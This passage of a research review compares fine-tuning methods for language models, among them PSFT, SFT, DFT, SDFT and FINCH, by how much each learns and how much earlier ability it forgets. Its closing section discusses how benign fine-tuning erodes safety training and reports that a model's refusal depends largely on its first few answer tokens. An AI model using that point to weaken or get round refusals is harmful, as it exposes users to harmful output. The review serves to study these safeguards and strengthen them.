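| Qwen3.5, PG-SFT | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 | 60.7% |
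| Qwen3, before training | 18 | 131 | 102 | 92 | 64.6% |
| Qwen3, SFT | 31 | 127 | 48 | 82 | 52.2% |
| Qwen3, SFT with KL penalty | 16 | 133 | 83 | 87 | 60.4% |
| Qwen3, PSFT | 12 | 125 | 108 | 88 | 63.5% |
| Qwen3, PG-SFT | 27 | 131 | 110 | 85 | 64.0% |

PSFT retained more than either SFT or the KL penalty on both models. But it solved one fewer target task than the untrained Qwen3.5. On Qwen3, it solved six fewer than the untrained model, while SFT solved thirteen more. Good retention means little when training has barely changed the model, and PSFT's divergence from the base Qwen3 was only 0.0014 per token on held-out records, compared with 0.2454 for SFT.

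The settings explain much of this. Li and colleagues used PSFT's published clipping threshold of 0.28 and learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and report no tuning of either. The other methods used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. PSFT's learning rates over its 96 updates add up to about 0.0001, compared with roughly 0.0013 for SFT on Qwen3.5 and 0.004 on Qwen3. The paper also lists LoRA among the settings common to all methods, and LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than training all the weights. On Qwen3, PSFT's 96 updates on batches of 32 cover only 3,072 records, less than one pass over the data, although the paper describes PSFT's budget as three passes.

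Li and colleagues acknowledge that PSFT is a reference point, not a budget-matched competitor. Their conclusion that PSFT fails to learn effectively from the demonstrations therefore applies only to these settings. The policy drifted so little in total that few tokens can have become 28% more likely between refreshes of the old policy, so the clip probably had little effect. Ordinary SFT at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ might have produced about the same scores.

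PG-SFT used the same learning rate and number of updates as SFT. On Qwen3.5 it solved as many target tasks as SFT, and its retention average did not fall below the base model's. This is better evidence for a restraint than any of the PSFT rows. The evidence for varying the restraint by turn is weaker. A control with a coefficient of 0.35 on every turn solved only 50 target tasks, but it solved 72 programming problems, and its retention average of 62.6% was higher than PG-SFT's. Each result comes from a single training run. SFT's drop in tool use on Qwen3, from 102 tasks to 48, is too large to be chance, but differences of five or six tasks out of 89 could be.

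On Qwen3.5, DFT solved 40 target tasks, fewer than any other method in the table. Li and colleagues found that it put the most weight on filler words and fixed formatting, and that the unlikely tokens it suppressed included key actions as well as quirks of style.

### The clip in robot training

*Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the clip, though in reinforcement learning. The experiment trained π0, a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions, on a single simulated task that it initially solved 25% of the time. The remaining columns show success rates, in per cent, on two sets of ten earlier tasks.

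| Training | Target task | Object tasks | Goal tasks | Average of earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 58 | 40 | 49 |
| SFT | 90 | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| PPO without the clip | 87 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| PPO with the clip | 95 | 45 | 32 | 39 |

All three methods learned the target task about equally well, so the clipped run did not retain more by learning less. The reported error margins correspond to 20 attempts at the target task and about 400 at the earlier ones, and the 36-point gap between the two PPO runs is far larger than those margins. PPO with the clip also made more localised changes, altering about 15% of the model's weights by more than 0.1%, compared with 30% for SFT.

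The paper concludes that the trust region is what prevents forgetting, and that learning from the robot's own attempts is not enough. The unclipped run supports the second claim. Testing the first would require a fourth run that uses a clip and fixed demonstrations, as in PSFT. Without that run, we can't rule out that the clip helps only in combination with the robot's own attempts.

A more specific reason for caution about language models is that, as in the PSFT ablation, the clip may mainly fix an instability caused by the importance ratio, which ordinary SFT doesn't have. PPO also uses negative advantages to teach the robot what to avoid, and its settings allow reuse of collected data, which is the situation Schulman and colleagues designed the clip for.

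For supervised data, the paper instead proposes Conservative SFT, which multiplies the loss on each example by $e^{-\text{loss}/\tau}$ and raises the temperature $\tau$ during training until the method becomes ordinary SFT. With π0, both methods reached 90% on the target task, but Conservative SFT kept 34% on the earlier tasks, while SFT kept 9%. A penalty for departing from the base model's outputs kept 5%, and LoRA kept 24%. Over all five combinations of model and benchmark, Conservative SFT's advantage over SFT averages 16 points, somewhat less than the margin of over 20% in the abstract.

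In language models, the loss on a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, so this remedy gives the token a weight of $p^{1/\tau}$. This is DFT at temperature $\tau=1$ and a milder version of it at higher temperatures. Other groups have tested both on text, with less success.

### Weighted losses at PSFT's learning rate

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained three general assistants, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, on about 25,000 problems from OpenR1-Math, the dataset that Zhu and colleagues used. It compared its own method, RPSFT, with SFT, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) and DFT. RPSFT uses the singular value decomposition to break each weight matrix into ranked pairs of input and output directions, then penalises changes to the part of the matrix that connects the top 768 input directions to the top 768 output directions. Every method trained all the weights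 at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with default values for its own settings. The scores below are percentages, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Mathematics | Out of domain | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9 | 47.7 | 66.1 |
| SFT | 29.7 | 45.7 | 62.7 |
| iw-SFT | 30.3 | 45.3 | 64.0 |
| DFT | 27.1 | 46.2 | 66.3 |
| RPSFT | 30.7 | 46.5 | 63.9 |

Importance weighting made little difference, raising the mathematics score by 0.6 points relative to SFT and lowering the out-of-domain average by 0.4. Its higher safety score comes entirely from Llama, where it scored 62.1 and SFT scored 57.8. DFT preserved the safety score but taught the models almost no mathematics, much as PSFT preserved the agents' earlier abilities without teaching them the target task. The safety result is hard to interpret because the paper calls the test only "Safety Benchmark" and doesn't describe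 its contents. The test could reward refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, or both.

DFT's results also cast doubt on the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, in which DFT sharply lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores on TruthfulQA and IFEval. In this study, the same model's TruthfulQA score did not fall, and its IFEval score fell only from 64.2 to 61.2. Models trained with DFT learned little mathematics in both studies, so that weakness looks real for assistants new to long reasoning. The heavy forgetting appeared only in Zhu and colleagues' study, where a higher learning rate could explain it.

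One comparison between the two papers favours PSFT. SFT's IFEval score fell by 9.8 points in the other paper's run on Qwen2.5-7B, while PSFT's fell by 0.9 points in Zhu and colleagues' run. The SFT run used PSFT's learning rate, and the reported training speeds imply small batches of 16 examples. Summed over training, its learning rates came to about 0.009, close to the 0.010 of the PSFT checkpoint that Zhu and colleagues selected. The SFT run is therefore nearly the control that their paper lacks.

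But other things must have differed as well. SFT gained only 1.3 points in mathematics here, compared with 10 points for SFT and 9 for PSFT in Zhu and colleagues' work. Before training, the Llama assistant scored 32.3 on IFEval in one paper and 78.1 in the other, although both used the loose version of the score. Because the baselines differ this much, the difference in forgetting can't be attributed to the clip.

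RPSFT had the best average in mathematics and, among the trained models, the best average out of domain. How much it retained depended on how much of each matrix it protected. On Qwen2.5-7B, protecting every direction left the out-of-domain score almost unchanged (55.2 against 55.3 at the start, in a one-sample test) but raised mathematics by only 0.6 points. Protecting 768 directions lowered the out-of-domain score to 53.2 and raised mathematics by 2.7 points. Most restraints have a similar setting, so testing a method at a single value shows only one point on its trade-off between learning and retention.

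### Smaller and adaptive learning rates

For ordinary SFT, the obvious setting to tune is the learning rate. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* recommends a small one and also proposes TALR, which weights each token's loss by $p^{1/\tau}$. With $\tau=2$, a token with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.1, ten times its weight under DFT.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, retested both ideas and added a third. Their schedule, FINCH, leaves the SFT loss alone and sets the learning rate at each step to

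$$\eta_i=\min\!\Big(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L_i+\varepsilon}},\ 5\times10^{-5}\Big),$$

where $\bar L_i$ is a running average of recent losses and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Below the cap, a loss of 4 gives half the rate of a loss of 1, and a loss of 0.25 gives double. The model therefore takes small steps at first, when the data are unfamiliar, and larger ones later. Ordinary schedules do the reverse after a brief warm-up.

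A gradient step of size $\eta$ can change the log-probability of an old answer by at most about a constant times $\eta$ times the length of the gradient. For one token with loss $L$, the gradient with respect to the logits has length at most $\sqrt{2L}$, by Pinsker's inequality. Forgetting per step is therefore at most a constant multiple of $\eta\sqrt L$, plus a smaller term.

That bound is loose for the low-probability tokens the schedule is meant to handle. For a token with probability 0.001, the loss is 6.9 and the bound is 3.7, but the push can never be longer than $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The total bound also grows with the number of steps, a weakness that Prashant and colleagues criticise in the theory behind the fixed small rate. They say their analysis motivates the schedule without showing that it is optimal, so the case for FINCH is experimental.

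They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks chosen to be unfamiliar: facts about 200 invented authors, undergraduate chemistry, and following instructions in Galician. Retention is the average change in score on four general tests (MMLU, IFEval and two tests of common sense). In the table below, the middle columns show averages over all six combinations of model and task. The last two columns show results for Qwen3-4B on the invented authors, where it scored 53.5% before training.

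| Method | Target gain, all six | Change on general tests, all six | Author facts | Change on general tests, author facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32.9 | −10.3 | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 23.6 | −0.8 | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| TALR | 20.8 | −2.8 | 62.5 | −2.5 |
| DFT | 18.4 | −3.9 | 55.8 | −1.1 |
| LoRA | 30.5 | −6.1 | 82.3 | −7.4 |
| FINCH | 34.0 | −0.7 | 83.3 | +0.1 |

Prashant and colleagues' headline result is that FINCH reduced forgetting by 93% relative to SFT. A small fixed learning rate reduced it by 92%, but the model learned less than with FINCH, keeping only 72% of SFT's gain on the target tasks. This shortfall varied widely. On Galician with Llama, the small rate scored 94% and SFT 97%, while the loss on the general tests was 1.8 points with the small rate and 8.5 with SFT. On the invented authors with Qwen, the small rate achieved only about two fifths of SFT's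 gain.

TALR and DFT learned less than small-rate SFT on average and forgot more. This fits the tasks, because the model assigns low probability to the tokens in an invented author's name, and both methods give such tokens little weight. Prashant and colleagues make a similar objection to limits on probability ratios, though they didn't test PSFT. PSFT's clip slows low-probability tokens the most, so unfamiliar facts would be a demanding test for it.

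The retest gives limited evidence about ordinary SFT because it covers only the two ends of the trade-off between target score and forgetting. Prashant and colleagues chose the SFT learning rate and checkpoint with the highest target score, regardless of forgetting. For the small-rate version, they chose the largest rate that lost less than 2 points on the general tests. A rate or checkpoint that scored two points lower on the target might have avoided half the forgetting. The retest also lacked a comparison between FINCH and a fixed schedule with a longer warm-up, so FINCH's benefit may not require adapting to the loss.

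They did check whether capping the overall length of the gradient would work as well. With Qwen on the author facts, scores on the general tests still fell by 8.3 points under a hundredfold tighter cap. A thousandfold tighter cap reduced that drop only to 7.1 points and lowered the target score by nearly 12 points.

Part of the drop in IFEval scores may again reflect a change in style, this time towards shorter answers. After SFT on the author facts, the average length of Qwen's IFEval responses fell from 1,066 tokens to 422.

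### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

The training data may matter more than the objective or the learning rate. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) studied two tasks on which earlier work had found that SFT memorises and RL generalises. In Sokoban, the model pushes boxes onto targets. In General Points, it combines four card values into an expression equal to 24. They trained on 3,981 Sokoban moves from a 6 × 6 grid with one box, and on 10,000 card problems in which the jack, queen and king always counted as 10.

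They then changed the instructions without making the task harder. The model had to write 1, 2, 3 and 4 in place of "up", "down", "left" and "right", or count every face card as 5 or 7. As SFT continued, accuracy on these variants typically rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. (Qwen2.5-7B on the card task was the exception.)

To find out why, Lin and colleagues gave the model the new instructions but scored its answers by the old rules. In Sokoban, success was then close to its normal level, so the model could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the new instructions. SFT hadn't trained it to use the instructions, because a sentence that is the same in every example can't help predict which answer comes next.

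To remedy this, Lin and colleagues varied that sentence. Each Sokoban example used four random words as the names of the moves, and the card problems used many different values for the face cards. Unmodified SFT then handled unseen instructions well and kept its accuracy on the original task. They also tried keeping the model close to its base version. This beat plain SFT on new instructions but helped less than varied prompts, and it could slightly reduce performance on the original task and on harder puzzles.

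Lin and colleagues tested harder puzzles with features that never appeared in training: 10 × 10 grids, two boxes, five cards, and card values from 14 to 19. Models trained only on final answers did much worse on these, and training on worked reasoning improved performance markedly. SFT with both varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or exceeded RL on these benchmarks.

The procedure still relied on RL, however, because the reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after RL training on the same task. The model wrote 16 attempts per problem, and Lin and colleagues kept the correct ones. Their result shows that SFT can pass on what an RL-trained model has learned, which is useful and takes less compute than repeating the RL, but it isn't evidence that demonstrations from any source would work as well.

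The study also uses variants of the training task as its new tests, so it doesn't measure retention. Zhu and colleagues did, by testing abilities that the mathematics training never exercised. Instruction following is relevant to both. If every training example calls for long reasoning, a model can learn to reason at length whatever the prompt asks for. Adding examples that request a short answer or a particular format might protect IFEval scores without any clip, but neither group tested this on the PSFT data.

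### What a fair comparison needs

The same learning rate can move PSFT and SFT models by different amounts, because PSFT makes eight small updates per batch and its weights differ from SFT's. A fair comparison should therefore search over learning rates and training lengths separately for each method, using the same number of trials and validation tests that don't count toward the final scores. It should also include an SFT run with exactly the same small batches and learning rate as PSFT. None of these studies includes such a run.

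Retention can be compared only between models that have learned the same amount. The robotics study came closest to meeting this condition, training its three main methods to between 87% and 95% on the target task. For language models, plotting target score against retention over many checkpoints would allow the same comparison. A method that never reaches the required target score has failed to learn, however much it retains, and averaging target and retention scores hides that failure. In the agent study, the control with a fixed coefficient averaged 61.0% over all four tests, compared with 60.6% for the untrained model, but it solved four fewer of the tasks it had trained on than the untrained model did.

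Larger differences between methods take fewer training runs to detect. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs requires about 17 runs per method. A difference twice as large requires about six. The SFT run in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* used 156 GPU-hours, so 17 runs of each of two such methods would take about 5,300 GPU-hours. The gaps of ten points or more in instruction following need far fewer runs than the one-point gaps in mathematics, so testing whether the clip matters would take less compute on instruction following.

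## Is it distance from the old model or the source of the data that causes forgetting?

A trust region protects a model's earlier abilities only if large changes to the model cause the forgetting. Another possible explanation is that SFT causes forgetting because its training text comes from another source, in which case the remedy would be to train on text the model generated itself. The two explanations are hard to separate because text from another source usually moves the model further from where it started. The experiments so far suggest that the source matters partly because it determines how far the model has to move, and that the size of each training step also matters.

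### Unseen rules after SFT and RL

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and RL on tasks whose rules change between training and testing, and its findings prompted much of the later work. The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images. In General Points, a card game where the goal is to make 24, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". Other tests changed only the appearance, from black suits to red ones or from New York to other cities.

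Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already undergone some SFT, and used equal compute on the changed rules. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
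| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The contrast is clear, but its cause isn't, because the RL runs not only used the model's own answers but also penalised wrong ones and let the model revise an answer after feedback from a checking program. In the text card game, RL improved performance on the new rule by 0.48 points with one checking step and by 5.99 with ten. RL also depended on SFT. Without it, every run failed because the model's answers rambled and left RL with nothing to score. RL also couldn't restore performance on the new rule when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT.

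Lin and colleagues later largely fixed SFT's failure on the card game by varying the instructions in training, with no change to the objective.

### Distance measured on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. They trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on mathematics, chemistry, tool use and a robot task. At the same new-task performance, the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was

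$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

the divergence from the base model on prompts from the new task. Computing it requires no data from the old tasks.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a much smaller network that classifies images. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on the clothing pictures, or 93% with the new model first in the divergence. Total variation explained 80%, and measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute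 the rest to noise in their estimates.

Two further experiments tested whether SFT could avoid the damage. For the digit task, the correct labelling closest to the base model can be calculated, and SFT on those labels forgot less than RL did. SFT on data from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. So the extra forgetting comes from the distribution that the data teach, not from the SFT loss itself.

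Another experiment separated the effect of the data's source from the effect of using wrong answers. On the chemistry task, SFT on the model's own correct answers, resampled during training, behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a preference method that penalises wrong answers but uses outside text, behaved like SFT. Using the model's own samples therefore mattered more than penalising wrong answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying conditions, that a policy gradient with rewards of 0 or 1 converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one. In the three-token model with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), where the second and third tokens are correct, that policy is (0, 0.667, 0.333), and its divergence from the start is 1.20 with the new policy first. If demonstrations always use the third token, SFT ends at (0, 0, 1), with a divergence of 2.30. However, the divergence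 that best predicts forgetting in experiments has the base model first. In that order both values are infinite, because both policies give the first token zero probability. The theorem therefore explains why RL stays close to the starting policy when the new policy comes first, which is not quite the measure that best predicts forgetting.

### Does distance cause the damage?

Divergence and forgetting could be correlated without one causing the other, since a higher learning rate or a longer run increases both. The experiment with ideal labels is stronger evidence because it changes the data and keeps the loss the same. But it gives SFT a target policy closer to the old model, whereas a trust region constrains how the model moves toward the original target. If fitting the demonstrations requires a policy far from the old model, a trust region can only slow the model's movement toward that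 policy or stop it before it gets there.

Reducing the measured distance from the base model doesn't always reduce forgetting. In the software-agent experiments of Li, Liang and colleagues, a KL penalty cut Qwen3.5's divergence from the base model by 41% relative to SFT but didn't improve average retention. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism by which a large divergence on the new task would disrupt old abilities.

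If distance from the base model causes forgetting, clipping SFT updates should improve retention only when the run ends closer to that model. Clipping limits how fast the model moves away but not how far it can go, so a long enough run could forget as much as unclipped SFT. Comparing PSFT and SFT at the same target score, and measuring how far each has diverged from the base model, would test this.

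### Training on the model's own text

If the source of the text is the problem, one remedy is to turn demonstrations into feedback on the model's own answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), which shares two authors with *RL's Razor*, introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this purpose:

1. The model answers the prompt without seeing the demonstration.
2. A teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the same model, receives the prompt and the demonstration. It computes next-token probabilities at every position of the model's answer.
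3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the SDFT teacher, given the demonstration, assigns them (0.4, 0.25, 0.35). If the loss is KL(teacher ‖ model), training pushes the logits by (−0.3, +0.05, +0.25). SFT on a demonstration of the third token would push them by (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9). SDFT's target is closer to the model's own distribution because the teacher still gives much of the probability to tokens the model already favored.

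The paper states the divergence in the opposite order, but Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) report in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that the paper's authors later clarified that their experiments put the teacher first. This clarification matters for *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), whose theory of SDFT assumes the order stated in the paper.

SDFT changes both the target and the source of the prefixes. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* separates these changes with gold-conditioned distillation, which keeps the teacher but takes the prefixes from the fixed demonstration. The averages below are for tool use on four models, with retention measured on five general tests.

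| Method | Target text | Tool use | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 44.6% | 64.0% |
| SFT | demonstration | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| Gold-conditioned distillation | demonstration, with teacher probabilities | 67.3% | 60.8% |
| SDFT | model's own answers, with teacher probabilities | 53.9% | 61.8% |

The softer target improved learning but barely changed retention. Training on the model's own answers gave better average retention but less learning. With Llama-3.1-8B, SDFT matched the base model's average on the general tests, but tool use fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. One likely reason is that a model's early attempts at an unfamiliar task are often wrong, and the teacher's predictions for how to continue a wrong answer may be poor.

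Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, proposed trajectory-mixed supervision, which doesn't require sampling from the model being trained. They first run ordinary SFT, save ten checkpoints and have each one answer every training prompt. They then restart from the base model and train it with the usual SFT loss, using the original answer a quarter of the time and a checkpoint's answer otherwise. The checkpoints' answers are near-policy rather than on-policy because they come from an earlier run of the same base model.

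SFT reduced Qwen2.5-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, from 80.5% to 42.7%. Trajectory-mixed supervision left it at 79.2%, close to GRPO's 80.2%. On the MATH benchmark, SFT raised the score from 62.0% to 80.3%, trajectory-mixed supervision raised it to 81.1%, and GRPO raised it to 81.5%.

But SFT on answers from the untouched base model also did badly, scoring 51.8% on ARC-Challenge. Those answers should have done almost no harm if the source of the text were decisive. Repeated training on one fixed answer per prompt may cause much of the damage, whoever wrote the answer, since a mixture of answers is harder to memorise.

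Khan and colleagues attribute forgetting to a growing mismatch between the model and its reference answers, which they measure by the loss on held-out examples. Their own SFT run on Qwen2.5-1.5B fits this explanation poorly. The held-out loss reached its lowest recorded value at step 1,000 and rose only afterwards. But by step 1,000, the ARC-Challenge score had already fallen from 66.9% to 52.3%, two thirds of its eventual drop to 45.2%.

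They also found that forgetting increased with KL divergence from the base model, and proved that this divergence limits how much the average score on a test can change. But the theorem applies to divergence measured on the test's prompts, and the experiments measured it on prompts from the new task.

Forgetting may also depend on how similar the model is to the one that wrote its training data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on 40,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B improved on some knowledge and planning tests and declined on many others, while Gemma-3-12B declined on every test outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3-14B's greater similarity to Qwen3-32B, although the two trained models also differed in other ways. RL also caused forgetting on some tests, so training on a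 model's own answers does not always prevent it.

### Ordinary SFT tuned for retention

Joshi and colleagues challenge the idea that SFT causes forgetting because it is off-policy. They first reran earlier comparisons, changing only SFT's learning rate and batch size. Each cell below shows the gain on the target task, followed by the average change on other tests, in percentage points.

| Target task and model | SFT, higher rate | SFT, lower rate | On-policy method |
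|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B | +26.1, −10.7 | +25.1, −1.4 | SDFT: +26.1, −0.6 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | GRPO: +12.0, −1.2 |
| IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | GRPO: +21.4, −2.0 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | GRPO: +8.7, −0.1 |
| IFEval, Llama-3.2-1B | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | GRPO: +21.6, −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared at the lower learning rate, though GRPO still retained more on the 1-billion-parameter model. Similarly, a model trained with SFT on chemistry and then on tool use lost the chemistry skill at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, but largely kept it when the second stage used $10^{-5}$ and a smaller batch.

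For their main comparison, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the US bar exam. They measured retention in nine categories: programming, instruction following, factuality, general knowledge, common sense, identifying what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful requests. They tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes for each method, and two teacher update speeds for SDFT. They chose the settings with the highest sum of gain on the target task and average change in retention, using validation questions for every task except tool use, which had only 97 test examples.

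| Target task | Method | Target gain | Retention loss | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.8 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 21.3 |

SFT did about as well as SDFT on two of the three tasks, but on the bar exam SDFT learned more and forgot about half as much. When Joshi and colleagues limited retention loss to three points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT gained 7.3. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but took about 1.9 times the resources to train. Choosing settings by target score alone made both methods forget more. On chemistry, it raised SFT's target gain by another 2.2 points but lowered its retention by another 7.1.

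These results weaken the idea that the source of the data causes forgetting, but they are compatible with distance being the cause. A lower learning rate may reduce forgetting because it keeps the model's outputs closer to the base model's. Joshi and colleagues found that how far the weights moved didn't distinguish harmful settings from harmless ones, but Shenfeld and colleagues had also found that weight changes were poor predictors of forgetting.

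In the MMLU runs on Llama-3.1-8B, many small steps did far less harm than fewer large ones. The lower-rate SFT run used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 16, and the other used $5\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 128. For a fixed number of passes over the data, the sum of the learning rates is proportional to the rate divided by the batch size, so the lower-rate run's total was 60% higher. Yet it forgot nothing on average, while the other lost 33 points. Based on this result, PSFT should retain well because it also takes many small steps, but ordinary SFT with the same steps might do so too.

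### Constraints that hold while a model forgets

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, examined a more direct form of protection. The trainer calculates the gradient of the loss on some old examples and removes any part of an update that would increase that loss. Let $u_t$ be the actual change in the weights at step $t$ and $h_t$ the stored gradient on the old examples. The total change in the loss on an old task is then

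$$\sum_t\big[\,h_t^\top u_t+a_t^\top u_t+s_t^\top u_t+r_t\,\big].$$

The constraint keeps only the first term from being positive. The second arises because the old examples don't fully represent the task ($a_t$), the third because the stored gradient is out of date ($s_t$), and the fourth because the loss curves over a finite step.

A two-dimensional example shows how this fails. Let the old loss be half the squared distance from the origin, and let the model start at (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5. The stored gradient is (1, 0), so a step of (0, 0.1) satisfies the constraint exactly. After eight such steps without refreshing the gradient, the model is at (1, 0.8) and the loss has risen to 0.82.

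In their main experiment, Ma and colleagues used a memory-saving form of LoRA to train Mistral-7B to label sentiment with codes. Where they applied the constraint made a large difference. Adam, a standard optimiser, combines recent gradients and rescales them before it changes the weights. The table shows the percentage of old answers retained on the original test and on a separate test that also required the response to stop correctly, along with accuracy on the new task.

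| Method | Original old test | Separate strict test | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.4 | 3.7 | 92.4 |
| One constraint, after Adam | 7.1 | 3.7 | 93.2 |
| One constraint, before Adam | 97.8 | 54.6 | 92.0 |
| Constraints by type of example, after Adam | 70.7 | 24.3 | 93.6 |
| Constraints by type of example, before Adam | 96.7 | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| Replay of old examples | 97.8 | 74.0 | 93.8 |

The constraint after Adam acts on how the weights actually move, yet it protected far less. The original test had only 23 questions for Mistral, but the separate test, with 120, showed the same effect of placement. Replay mixes old examples into the new data, which pushes the model back towards its old answers, whereas a constraint only forbids some moves. Replay wasn't always better. On an information-extraction task, 97.9% of old answers survived the strict test after plain SFT, compared with 75.2%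 with replay.

PSFT's clip acts before Adam, but it uses no information about old tasks. It limits the probability ratios of tokens in the new data, so it doesn't keep any of the four terms from being positive. But together with a low learning rate, it can keep each step short. The bound on the curvature term grows with the square of the step length, so dividing one step into five equal ones reduces their combined bound to a fifth. The other terms don't shrink this way. This analysis predicts that PSFT will still cause forgetting when the new task directly conflicts with an old one, and that replay would add protection the clip can't provide.

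### Correct answers in a borrowed style

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) showed that SFT can cause forgetting even if every demonstration is correct and every task follows the same rule. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all correctly answer 2 + 2, but a demonstrator may prefer one of them. SFT teaches this preference, whereas RL rewards all three equally.

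Suppose a model has three tokens for "yes" and three for "no". It gives the "yes" tokens probabilities of 0.34, 0.03 and 0.03, and each "no" token 0.20. The total for "no" is 0.60, but always choosing the most likely token produces "yes", because most of the probability for "yes" is on one token.

Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple linear model that answers with one token. The model starts out perfect on the old task and has no preferred style. The new task has prompts with a different average, and its demonstrator has a stronger style preference for one answer than for the other. SFT then causes errors on both tasks early in training, while RL with exact gradients causes none. Continued training with small enough steps eventually removes the errors. In simulations with eight tasks, SFT forgot at every learning rate tested, even without sampling noise. When the demonstrator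 used all styles equally, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared without sampling noise, but SFT still made more errors than RL when both trained on a small sample of prompts.

Clipping would slow the growth of a style preference without reversing it, because training still raises the probability of every demonstrated token that isn't clipped. It would help most if stylistic tokens reached the limit more often than tokens that carry the answer. They may do so, since the words that PSFT clipped most include "wait" and "alternatively". The theory also predicts that rewriting the demonstrations in several equally common styles would reduce forgetting under ordinary SFT.

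## Does limiting drift protect safety training?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and to answer honestly. Later fine-tuning on an unrelated task can erode these existing abilities. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that even common, harmless datasets can weaken safety training, though less than harmful data does. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same effect in Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code, and treats it as a case of catastrophic forgetting. Filtering out harmful training examples doesn't prevent this, because these datasets contain none.

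Researchers don't agree on why fine-tuning weakens safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations, including that safety training mostly affects the first words of an answer, that it depends on a small share of the parameters, and that safe models occupy a "basin" of parameter values which fine-tuning can leave. The best-developed constraint on SFT for safety builds on the first of these.

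### The opening of a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when given "I apologize, but I cannot" as the start of its answer. Whether a model refuses therefore depends largely on the first few tokens of its answer.

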